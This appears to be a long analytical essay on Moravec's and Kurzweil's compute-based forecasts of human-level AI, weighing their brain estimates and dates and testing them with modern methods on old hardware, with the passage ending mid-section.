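According to a description of *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), Moravec believed that machines would reach human equivalence within forty years. Kirkus Reviews quoted the book's opening sentence, in which he expects robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

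Moravec's forecast for humanlike performance was therefore 2028, with 2038 for widespread use. "Human equivalence" in the heading could be read as meaning only the hardware, but the 1998 preface speaks of humanlike performance, and it would be odd for Moravec to misremember his main forecast after ten years. His date for the supercomputer was 2010, and as a hardware forecast it did well. Yudkowsky says he "just about nailed" it and puts the actual year at 2008. It happened even earlier, since in 2004 Moravec could already point to several supercomputers above 10 trillion operations per second, including one that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

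### The estimate of 1998

Moravec's 1998 paper has the version of the brain estimate that people usually quote. The human retina sends about a million edge and motion signals to the brain, and it refreshes them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each such detection. The retina's work is therefore worth

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS.

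The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second. That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure was for efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does without copying each cell.

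The new total was ten times the 1988 figure because Moravec now scaled up by volume instead of by number of neurons. Brain neurons tend to be larger than retinal ones, and he thought evolution would have maximized the computing done by a given volume of tissue, whether it held one large cell or two small ones.

The journal that published Moravec's paper also published comments from several readers and his replies, as *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER* (Hanson, 1998). Anders Sandberg objected that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS might be too small, but this seems to be a slip, since a smaller multiplier gives a smaller answer, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also made an estimate by counting the signals that pass between clusters of about 100 neurons. With 10^14 links each carrying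 100 signals a second, he got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals is a poor measure, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". He granted that the retina might be atypical, in either direction.

The results of these methods differ by a factor of up to 10,000. Moravec thought a forecast was still possible because he believed that computers had begun to double in power every year. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes only about thirteen years.

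He also checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS against chess. Deep Blue had matched Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec took this as support because he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to something as unnatural as chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction. If Deep Blue had needed only 300,000 MIPS, a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. Only a machine that needed more than 100 million MIPS would have contradicted the estimate, so the chess result is consistent with it but adds very little support.

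Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He thought the best supercomputers would reach that speed within about ten years, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people were available for much less. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

The 100 million MIPS is the computing power needed to run a robot's human-level brain. Moravec's factory computers for training would be a thousand times as powerful, performing 10^17 operations per second, and could put a learning program through thirty years of experience in eleven days. If the robot's computer cost $1,000, the factory's would cost around $1 million. A manufacturer could easily afford that, so the training requirement need not delay his date. The requirement would matter a great deal to a forecast that human-level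 AI will arrive with the first supercomputer to equal the brain, because that machine would be a thousand times too slow to train at the same rate.

He expected human-level AI to arrive later than the cheap hardware. A description of his next book, *Robot*, puts human-level machines at 2040 and machines that surpass people at 2050. In the book, he imagines four generations of robots, with minds roughly like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, and gives each a decade. According to *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the first generation would run from 2000 to 2010, which puts the human one in the 2030s. This is delayed sufficiency, with a delay of about ten years. Moravec explained in the preface that he had set the schedule by matching each animal's brain to the rising power of computers. He did not base the delay on any study of how long software takes.

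### Faster typewriters or more monkeys

Moravec revealed most about his position in his answers to the economist Robin Hanson. Moravec held that AI had made little progress for thirty years because its researchers had been stuck with 1 MIPS computers. Hanson asked whether he would therefore sack most AI researchers and give supercomputers to the rest.

Moravec was sure that other bottlenecks would appear with "100 Teraops dumped on a few researchers overnight". A hundred teraops is 10^14 operations per second, which was his estimate for the human brain. He therefore accepted that computing power equal to the brain's would not be immediately sufficient, at least for a small group that suddenly acquired it.

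Moravec added that, in the circumstances of 1998, computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". He meant that it was close to a binding constraint, though not the only factor. If a company such as Microsoft gave its researchers much more computing power, he expected their work to speed up, but by less than the increase in power. He expected competition to lead companies to the best trade-off "between faster typewriters and more monkeys", meaning between more computing power and more researchers.

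A few days later he turned this intuition into a simple model. It assumes that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that the workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, and that the cost of computing halves every year. It also assumes that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times what the workstation has. A million is about twenty doublings, so an ordinary workstation is powerful enough in year 20. Moravec then worked out what would happen if fewer researchers shared the same $100 million computer budget.

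| Researchers | Computing for each, per year | Year in which the hardware is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

In the model, the saved salaries go unspent. Also spending them on computers would bring the last three dates forward by about a year at most.

In every row, AI arrives on time only if the researchers have also made the necessary discoveries by then. Moravec assumed that a thousand people could make them in twenty years. He did not think ten people could do it in fourteen, because they could not try enough things. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Cutting the field by 99% would bring the hardware forward by only six years, and there would probably be nobody able to use it to build AI.

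This explains why he had lost interest in the crash programmes of his youth. Another commentator, David Villa, asked why someone shouldn't immediately spend tens of millions of dollars on a supercomputer for AI. Moravec answered that the computing power one can buy grows in proportion to spending, but exponentially with time. He was happy to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", about when, according to his model, an ordinary workstation would be ready.

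Hanson pointed out that Moravec's model did not specify how many trials AI needed, what each one cost, or how the number of successful trials depended on researchers and machines. Without these details, Moravec could only assume that a thousand people would finish in year 20. Hanson added that if large teams were as efficient as small ones, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

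Moravec expected the software to arrive on time because of how evolution had produced human intelligence. He argued that natural selection had needed no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, including failures, and had proceeded through small steps that were each useful in themselves. Engineers could take similar steps, with the biological solutions to guide them. He calculated that information technology was retracing the evolution of nervous systems at about ten million times the original speed.

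The argument makes it likely that a path of small improvements to human-level AI exists, but it provides much less evidence of how long that path is for engineers. The figure of ten million in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) compares the growth of computers' capacity with that of nervous systems, so it measures how fast hardware was improving. The dispute was over whether software would improve as fast.

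Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence in Poland, put the objection more directly. He wrote that speed is one necessary condition and the proper structure of an intelligent machine is another. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is a thousandth the size of ours, while by his estimate computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This is an argument that speed is necessary, but Duch had already accepted that and was questioning whether speed was enough.

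### Where this leaves each claim and each date

Moravec left open whether human-level AI as a whole strictly required more computing power. In his essay *ripples and puddles* (2000), he wrote "We don't know" about whether programs with humanlike intelligence could run on existing computers, as McCarthy's side believed. He thought the idea plausible for reasoning but preposterous for seeing and hearing, where the raw data alone could overwhelm a computer.

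In the same essay, Moravec explains that the computing power needed depends on how closely programmers imitate the brain. Imitating it neuron by neuron takes more power, perhaps a lot more, but less invention, because programmers can copy the wiring. Imitating it in larger pieces takes less power, but the programs are harder to find and might take geniuses whole lifetimes. His figure of 10^14 assumes imitation at an intermediate level, that of the retina's edge detectors. Moravec was therefore claiming historical necessity, in the sense that people with much less computing power than this were unlikely to find the program in any reasonable time.

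By 1998 at the latest, Moravec held the delayed version of the sufficiency claim. He expected cheap hardware before 2030 and human-level machines by about 2040, provided that a large robot industry grew up in the meantime. He wrote in 2000 that no great intellectual leaps would be required, because "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice". Only his 1976 remark about brute force made a stronger claim, and he did not defend it in his later replies.

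Moravec claimed throughout that computing power was the binding constraint on human-level AI. In 1976 he described the shortage of it as "distorting", and his 1998 chapter summary opens with "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." His reputation rests mostly on this claim.

His dates have done less well than his reputation suggests, although three of the eight forecasts below are not yet due.

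| Written | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 10^12 | $1 million buys human-equivalent hardware by 1986 | Wrong |
| 1976–78 | about 10^12 | Human-level AI possible in ten years, with a crash programme | Untested, since nobody paid for one |
| Late 1970s | about 10^12 | Enough power in a supercomputer in twenty years, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Untested, for the same reason |
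| 1988 | 10^13 | Human-equivalent supercomputer before 2010 | Right |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Human-level AI on personal computers by about 2028 | Not yet due |
| 1998 | 10^14 | "AI around 2020" | Wrong |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Human-equivalent home computers before 2030 | Not yet due |
| 1998 | 10^14 | Human-level machines by 2040 | Not yet due |

In 1976 Moravec forecast that human-level AI was ten years away. Soon afterwards he said twenty years, and in both 1988 and 1998 he said forty. Most of the delay came from a cut in the amount he thought anyone would pay for such a machine, from billions of dollars to $1,000. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, that cut, at least a millionfold, added at least thirty years to the forecast. His estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain also rose a hundredfold, which added only ten years.

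## What Kurzweil claimed, from 1999 to 2024

Between 1999 and 2008, Kurzweil wrote repeatedly, and more explicitly than Moravec, that human-level AI needs hardware as powerful as the brain, but that such hardware would not be enough. He expected the software to follow about ten years after the cheap hardware and to come mainly from research on the brain. The AI systems that succeeded did not come mainly from that research, and in explaining their success he has given hardware a larger role than before.

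### "Necessary but not sufficient"

In the prologue to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that computers would match the brain's memory capacity and speed by around 2020. He added that this "will not automatically result" in machines as flexible as people, because the software is "equally important".

By January 2000, Kurzweil was saying that computing power was necessary but not sufficient for machine intelligence. He gave this answer when Zacks (2000), in *The Story of the 21st Century*, asked him how faster computers would become intelligent ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he again called hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition". On page 126 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he wrote that "hardware computational capacity is necessary but not sufficient"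 and that understanding the software is "even more critical". He made the same claim in Scientific American in 2008.

Some readers thought Kurzweil believed that more computing power was enough to produce intelligence. A reviewer of his 1999 book in The New York Review of Books asked why, on Kurzweil's view, more computing power "automatically" generates more intelligence, although Kurzweil had used that word to deny it. The reviewer answered that Kurzweil thinks intelligence consists of applying the right formulas in the right combination. Those formulas are software, so even on this reading faster hardware isn't enough.

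Some passages in the book do invite the misunderstanding. In the summary of chapter four, Kurzweil writes that "simple methods combined with heavy doses of computation" will solve a surprisingly wide range of problems. Near the end of the prologue, he expects computers as complex as the brain to understand abstractions and subtleties. These remarks are less precise than the formula, which he repeated for years, so the formula is a better guide to what he thought.

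### The brain estimate and the dates

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting the connections between neurons, because he thought that most of the brain's calculation happens there:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

That is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure. Kurzweil called his own figure conservatively high. Like Moravec, he thought computers were improving too fast for such differences to matter much. If computing power doubles every year, it grows 200-fold in less than eight years.

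He took the yearly doubling from a graph of 49 calculators and computers. The speed that $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the end of the century. He explained this acceleration with a small mathematical model. People need knowledge to build better computers, and better computers help them gain that knowledge faster, so both grow exponentially. If people also spend more on computers each year, the doublings come faster. The model includes only knowledge of how to build computers, so it can give a date for hardware but not for the software of intelligence.

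The table combines his forecasts from the 1999 book, the 2001 essay and the 2008 article.

| Date | Hardware | Software and brain research |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A $1,000 computer does 10^12 calculations per second | |
| 2010 | Supercomputers match the brain | |
| 2010s | | Computers can read documents and model what they have read |
| About 2020 | A $1,000 computer matches the brain | |
| 2020s | | Researchers make complete, detailed maps of the brain |
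| 2029 | A $1,000 computer matches 1,000 brains | People have largely mastered the software of intelligence |
| About 2030 | | Robots the size of blood cells can scan the brain from inside |

Yearly doubling alone is too slow to meet the 2020 date. Starting from 10^12 calculations per second in 2009, eleven doublings give about 2 × 10^15 by 2020, a tenth of what Kurzweil thought the brain does. An assumption in his 2001 essay could fill the gap. For the years after 2000, he counted only the simple calculations that neural networks use, which he thought specialised circuits could do at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary chips. He estimated that this saved about six years. Even so, the essay's model gives 2023 for the $1,000 machine, though its text says around 2020.

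Whichever date one uses, hardware stops being the obstacle well before human-level AI arrives. On this schedule, software is the binding constraint from about 2020 to 2029, because any researcher can afford a computer as powerful as the brain but nobody knows how to program it to match human intelligence.

Kurzweil's forecasts did leave uses for extra computing power in that last decade. He wrote in Scientific American that massive computation is the main element in sharper brain imaging, so faster computers would help researchers find the software. They would also shorten training. In *The Singularity*, a talk published around 2001 by the online magazine Edge, he said that a human-level machine would need an education but could get through twenty years of one in a few days or weeks. Twenty years at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second is about 1.3 × 10^25 calculations. The $1,000 computer he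 predicted for 2020 would need the full twenty years to do that many, while the one he predicted for 2029 would need about a week.

### How the software was supposed to arrive

Around 2001, Kurzweil defended the software half of his forecast against Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality. Lanier had argued that software was not improving the way hardware was. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil cited speech recognition as a counterexample. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that knew 1,000 words, couldn't follow continuous speech and took three hours to train. By the time he replied to Lanier, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words, followed continuous speech and took five minutes to train. This shows that the products improved enormously, but it is weaker evidence that programming methods did, because the later program also ran on a much faster computer.

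His estimate for programmers themselves was far more modest: he thought their productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. In his experience, three or four people could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. That is a gain of roughly ten to twenty times, consistent with the sixteenfold gain from four doublings over that period.

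At these rates, programmers would become about 25 times as productive between 2001 and 2029, while a dollar would buy about 270 million times as much computing. If people had to write human-level AI by hand, a 25-fold gain might be far too small to meet Kurzweil's schedule. He agreed with Lanier that hardware alone would not be enough, and he proposed two ways around the slow growth in programmers' productivity.

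The one he found most compelling was to copy the brain. Researchers would scan it in enough detail to see how each region works, model the region mathematically, and run the model on a computer. They could begin by slicing and scanning frozen brains, then use better versions of magnetic resonance imaging, and eventually send tiny robots through the blood vessels. Kurzweil thought that the speed and resolution of scanning were doubling every year, like computing power, and that researchers built models soon after they had the data.

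Kurzweil had one good example in the work of Lloyd Watts, an engineer who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions that process sound. When Watts's program prepared the sound for a speech recogniser, the combination could pick out one speaker against background noise, which according to Edge no earlier system had managed. This is evidence that copying the brain can produce useful software. But the auditory system, like the retina that Moravec used, is one of the better-understood parts of the nervous system, and success there may not carry over to the regions that plan and reason.

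Kurzweil also compared the task to the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics pointed out that it would take thousands of years at the existing speed, but it finished slightly early because the machines kept getting faster. The comparison works well for scanning but less well for understanding, since a complete list of someone's genes doesn't explain how the body works.

The other way round the problem was to let programs organise themselves. Neural networks learn from examples, and genetic algorithms improve programs by copying, varying and selecting them, so nobody has to write every rule. Kurzweil expected these methods to matter, though he denied that they were an easy short cut. In 1999 he described combining large neural networks with other methods to build computers that would read all the world's literature. This part of his forecast resembles the large language models of the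 2020s much more closely than his plans for brain scanning do.

### Was ten years enough?

Kurzweil argued that computing power would be sufficient for human-level AI, but only after a delay. He expected cheap hardware around 2020 and thought research would supply the software within about nine years. The forecast depends on that nine-year estimate, for which he gave little support.

In AI Impacts' reconstruction, Kurzweil argues in *The Singularity Is Near* that researchers already turn brain data into working models quickly. He says that the resolution of scanning tools and the amount of data both double every year, and that models follow closely behind the data. He concludes that understanding of the brain also grows exponentially and will be complete in time. AI Impacts points out that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware.

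A growth rate can't predict a date unless we also know how much growth is needed. If brain data doubles every year, researchers will have enough in ten years if they need a thousand times as much as they have now, but in thirty if they need a billion times as much. The argument also assumes that understanding grows as fast as data, but researchers could easily collect a thousand times as many brain scans without understanding the brain a thousand times as well.

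Kurzweil's dates for brain research were also late for software due in 2029. In 1999 he told The Christian Science Monitor, in *'Human' machines*, that by 2029 it would be possible to scan someone's brain and record every detail that matters to its processing. Two years later he called it conservative to expect detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, or by about 2031, which would be too late for the software. He could reply that this estimate was cautious, and that programmers need only the general design of each region because much of the wiring repeats, while only someone copying a particular person's mind needs every connection. Even so, the schedule left little room for delay.

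His better-known forecast, that the Singularity will come in 2045, depends on the same software. He used the term for a time when technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends at least $10^12 a year on computing. One year's new computers then add 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second, about as much as all human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's new computers have a billion times the power of all human brains.

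AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil doesn't explain why the Singularity should come at a billion times the power of all human brains combined rather than a smaller multiple. The calculation also leaves out software, which is reasonable if human-level software exists from 2029. If the software is late, the Singularity may be late too.

### Paul Allen and the difficulty of the brain

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research, attacked the forecast in 2011. He thought that the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it, because each discovery reveals new complications that require new theories. He therefore expected progress in brain science to slow down even if scanners and computers kept improving, whereas Kurzweil assumed it would speed up.

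Kurzweil answered that the brain's design must be fairly simple because it has to fit into the genome. He had already made the calculation in 2001. The human genome holds about a billion bytes of information, but he estimated that only about 100 million remain once repetition is removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. An adult brain holds thousands of trillions of bytes, but he argued that nearly all of that comes from learning.

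This is a good argument that the brain's starting design is much simpler than a finished brain, but it doesn't show that the design is easy to discover. Someone with a copy of Microsoft Word could still find it extremely hard to work out how the program was written. The genome is even harder to work out, because its instructions take effect only through the chemistry of a growing body. Since even a short description can take a very long time to understand, Allen could have accepted Kurzweil's figures and kept his objection.

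AI researchers did not have to settle the dispute, because they found that a fairly short program could define a large neural network, which could then learn most of its content. Kurzweil was right that a simple design and a lot of learning can produce impressive abilities, but engineers did not get the design by reverse-engineering the brain.

### How Kurzweil later explained deep learning

Deep learning means training neural networks that have many layers, each taking its input from the layer below. In *Future of Intelligence*, a lecture at MIT in about 2018, Kurzweil gave two main reasons for its success. Researchers had begun to use many layers, and computers had become fast enough to run very large networks on very large amounts of data. He also mentioned a mathematical obstacle. The signals that adjust the connections tended to vanish or explode as they passed through many layers, and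 researchers could train networks of 100 layers only after they found a way to control these signals.

He told the students that the human brain does not use deep learning or backpropagation, so by his own account the method behind the recent advances was not copied from the brain. Kurzweil had still kept trying to use the brain's design. At Google he led about 45 people who were building a language system as a hierarchy of modules, which is how he believed the neocortex, the brain's thin outer layer, works. However, each module learned by backpropagation. He had used other statistical methods in the 1980s, but he told the audience that since backpropagation was available, "we might as well use it."

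Kurzweil worried more about data than about computing power. He quoted a saying in the field that "life begins at a billion examples" and said he had joined Google partly because it had that many. AlphaGo, the program that went on to beat the best human Go players, was only a fair player after learning from a million human moves. It became far stronger by playing against itself, which gave it as many examples as it needed.

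Kurzweil doubted that language would be so easy, because nobody had labelled the billions of available sentences with their meanings. Large language models don't need these labels because they learn to predict the next word, which the text already contains. Researchers had used next-word prediction long before 2018, but it became powerful only in much larger networks. Computing power therefore contributed more to progress in language than he expected in the lecture.

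Six years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil told the story with more emphasis on hardware. He recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt had built the Perceptron, a neural network with one layer that could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or typeface changed. Rosenblatt told him that the problem could be fixed by feeding the output of one layer into another, and then another. Rosenblatt hadn't tried it, and he died in 1971. According to Kurzweil, most of the field ignored neural networks until the mid-2010s, when "hardware advances finally unlocked their latent potential". He calculates that the computing power a dollar buys grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. He compares neural networks to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which had to wait for lighter and stronger materials.

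This is a stronger claim than the one he made between 1999 and 2008. In 2005 he considered understanding the software of intelligence even more critical than having the hardware. In 2024 he counted being able to solve problems with neural networks "without understanding them" as an advantage. If Rosenblatt had the essential idea in 1964 and lacked only powerful enough machines, computing power was the binding constraint on neural networks for about fifty years.

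Kurzweil's own evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. He blames much of the delay on *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network like Rosenblatt's could not perform certain simple tasks. He writes that the book ended most funding for neural networks, and that Minsky later regretted its influence. Lost funding is a different obstacle from slow computers, though he adds that networks with many layers would have needed more computing power and data than anyone could practically supply. Researchers also had to solve the problem of vanishing signals, which he described in the lecture as fairly straightforward, though a solution can look that way once somebody has found it.

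The comparison with Leonardo has the same weakness. His best-known designs for flying machines had flapping wings, while the aeroplanes that eventually flew had fixed wings, so a better design mattered a great deal, as did better materials and engines.

In the introduction to his 2024 book, Kurzweil attributes recent breakthroughs to new algorithms and large amounts of data, but he also writes that cheaper computing directly or indirectly makes possible almost all the advances he expects.

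### Which of the claims Kurzweil made

**Necessity.** Kurzweil held that computing power was necessary, but he did not mean 2 × 10^16 calculations per second as a strict minimum. In the 2001 essay he accepted that efficient models such as Watts's need only about a thousandth of the computation that the neurons could theoretically perform. The same saving across the whole brain would lower the requirement to 2 × 10^13, below even Moravec's figure. A human-level program running at 10^15 would therefore not have surprised him much. His claim is best read as one about historical necessity. In the story about Rosenblatt, for example, someone had the idea early, but people could not make it work well without far more computing power.

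From 1999 to 2008, Kurzweil consistently denied **immediate sufficiency**, the idea that human-level AI would arrive as soon as computers were powerful enough. His 2024 book also kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI, although on his original schedule a $1,000 computer should already have matched the brain by 2024.

Kurzweil claimed **delayed sufficiency**, meaning that human-level AI would follow some years after computers became powerful enough. The delay is about nine years if counted from when personal computers reach that power, and nineteen if counted from when supercomputers do. Either way the deadline is 2029, so the forecast is not yet due in December 2026. Kurzweil measures success by the Turing test, and he has bet on the result with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test. He believes that passing would take the full range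 of human intelligence. If a machine passes by 2029 but cannot do some important kinds of intellectual work, he will win the bet without having shown that human-level AI, in the sense used here, arrived on time.

Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, that would also do little to support Kurzweil's original reasons for choosing the date. He had argued that the software would be ready because knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but the leading AI systems did not depend on that knowledge. Its arrival would still count in favour of delayed sufficiency, because he never called brain research the only route.

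Kurzweil's account of the binding constraint has changed over time. In his early schedule, software is the constraint from about 2020, while in his 2024 history, hardware was the constraint on neural networks until the mid-2010s. Both could be true, since they cover different years. But he did change his view of the years before 2010. At the time he thought that researchers most needed to understand the brain, and he now thinks that they already had a good enough idea and most needed faster computers.

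## Testing whether the computing power was necessary

One way to test whether AI needed a certain amount of computing power is to run today's best methods on the computers of an earlier date. If a modern program on a 1994 desktop computer can do what took a supercomputer in 1997, the supercomputer was not strictly necessary, because a better program could have replaced it.

Every success of this kind sets an upper limit on the computing power a task needs, and better programs may later lower that limit. A failure doesn't establish a minimum, because a better program might have succeeded on the same hardware. For example, no desktop computer in 1994 could win a match against the world chess champion at tournament speed, but this didn't prove that desktop computers were too slow.

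For the test to be fair, the old computer must also have no more memory than it had at the time. Training a program on today's machines and copying it to an old one shows that the old machine could run the program, but not that anyone could have produced it back then.

### Chess on a desktop computer of 1994

Michael Hippke tried this with chess in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs, which search through possible moves. To imitate older computers, he limited how many positions it could examine in each game, which has much the same effect as a slower processor. He then simulated 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of the program and against older programs, which gave him an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) for each speed. He used old speed tests to convert the speeds to MIPS and estimated the error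 at under 50%.

Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 on a 2019 computer. When slowed to 68 MIPS, it dropped to 2,850, Kasparov's level. A desktop with a 100 MHz 486 processor, on sale from 1994, managed 70 MIPS. With the right program, then, an ordinary computer could have played as well as Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts the program's rating on a typical 1997 desktop at about 3,000. At 150 points above Kasparov's level, it could expect to score about 70% against him.

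Moravec rated Deep Blue as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much as Stockfish needed. Hippke estimates that better methods gained only a factor of 100 to 1,000, or about ten years of hardware progress, because he compares Stockfish with the ordinary chess programs of each period. Either way, the result further weakens Moravec's use of chess to check his estimate of the brain, since 68 MIPS would mean that Kasparov applied less than a millionth of his brainpower to the game. More likely, the compute a program needs for a task is a poor guide to how much the brain uses.

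The experiment's weak point is memory. In the discussion below his post, Hippke said he had given Stockfish a gigabyte, which a 486 could have used but was almost unheard of at the time. A participant in the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* recalled that such computers usually had 4 to 8 megabytes, less than a hundredth as much. The same thread includes an estimate that Stockfish 11, a later version, would be rated 2,900 to 2,950 on a 75 MHz Pentium, so a slightly newer machine might have been enough in any case.

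Hippke also found limits to what better methods can do. On the still slower 386 computers of the late 1980s, Stockfish's advantage over the programs of the day shrank. Chess programs based on neural networks also lost more strength than Stockfish when he slowed them down, so modern AI may not adapt to slow computers as well as traditional chess programs do.

Championship chess, at least, does not strictly require much more than 70 MIPS. More computing power may still have been historically necessary, because Stockfish's programmers refined it on computers much faster than a 486.

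### Reading digits with the computers of 1989

Neural networks have to learn before they can do anything, so a fair test has to include the training. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had about 1,000 units and 9,760 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and it learned from 7,291 tiny images. Training took three days on a workstation. The network misread 5% of the 2,007 test digits.

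Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt this network in 2022. The original images were lost, so he made a similar set from a larger collection. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and made 82 mistakes. To see what he could have achieved in 1989 with the methods of 2022, he then improved the training in steps without making the network larger.

Most of the improvement came from two simple changes. Shifting the images by up to one pixel, so that the network saw more variety, helped cut the mistakes from 72 to 43. Randomly switching off some of the units during training, together with using a simpler type of unit, cut the mistakes to 32. The final version needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken about twelve days on the old workstation. LeCun's group could have waited that long, so the 1989 computer could have produced much better results than it did.

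More data would also have helped. With 50,000 images instead of 7,291, Karpathy's copy made 54 mistakes using the old methods and 24 using the new ones. He then ran out of easy improvements and concluded that he would need a larger network, and therefore a faster computer. This is slight evidence that the computing power was necessary, but it comes from one person's side project, and somebody else might have found further improvements.

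### Small language models on old computers

Since 2025, hobbyists have run small language models on very old machines. The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Yeo (2025) wrote software that runs such models under DOS, the main PC operating system before Windows. According to Hackaday's *Will It Run Llama 2?* (2025), a model with 260,000 parameters, trained on simple stories, produced about two tokens a second on a 486 PC. Even a Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s, can run a transformer with 25,000 parameters, at about a minute per token (FeedBagel's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*).

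*Running Llama on Windows 98*, by the AI software company EXO Labs, reports how fast language models ran on a Pentium II, a processor from the late 1990s. The last column of the table adds a rough estimate, based on those speeds, of how long the same computer would take to train each model. The estimate uses the rules of thumb that running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, that training takes about six, and that a model should learn from about 20 tokens per parameter.

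| Parameters | Tokens per second when running | Time to train on the same computer |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39 | 5 days |
| 15 million | 1 | 28 years |
| 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimated) | 200,000 years |

A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as long to produce a token but a hundred times as long to train, because it also needs ten times as much training text. The computer could therefore run the billion-parameter model, if it had enough memory, but could not feasibly train it. At nearly two minutes per token, a 300-word answer would take about half a day.

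Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that a hobbyist trained a transformer on a PDP-11, a common minicomputer of the 1970s. According to a summary on daily.dev, the network had a single layer and fitted into 32 kilobytes of memory. It learned to reverse a sequence of digits in 350 steps, which took five and a half minutes. The programmer had to use whole numbers instead of decimals, look up certain functions in tables, and tune the learning speed of each layer by hand.

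This shows that people in the 1970s could have trained a transformer if they had thought of one. They would have had little reason to be impressed, though, since an ordinary program of a few lines can reverse digits perfectly. Even for this tiny network, the programmer relied on later tools, working out the design in modern software before writing it in the PDP-11's machine language.

### How fast a fixed result gets cheaper

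These re-runs cover only a few tasks. For harder ones, yearly changes in the price of the same result can help show how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that this price falls about 13-fold a year.

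Their main example is a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Better methods account for only part of this fall, because cheaper chips also lower prices. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of compute. With AI prices falling 13-fold a year, that means compute prices fall about 1.5-fold a year at a compound rate. Dividing 13 by 1.5 leaves between eight- and ninefold a year for everything else, which includes business decisions as well as better methods. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up, and one reader objected that investors may be subsidising the prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) likewise divides the fall into economic forces,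 cheaper hardware and better algorithms. It also cites estimates ranging from about threefold to 24-fold a year, depending on the mathematics benchmark.

The price of a given score also falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year at first to less than fivefold a year two years later. Because of this slowdown, we can't assume that the price will keep falling thirteenfold a year for a decade, which would come to more than a hundred billion-fold.

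More importantly, these are the costs of running a model. A company can use a lot of compute to train a small model that is cheap to run. A 13-fold fall in price therefore doesn't mean that a company could train the model with a thirteenth of the compute.

### What could a 1998 supercomputer have done?

The best supercomputers of 1998 operated at roughly 3 million MIPS, or 3 × 10^12 operations per second. Suppose one of them ran today's methods for a year with plenty of memory.

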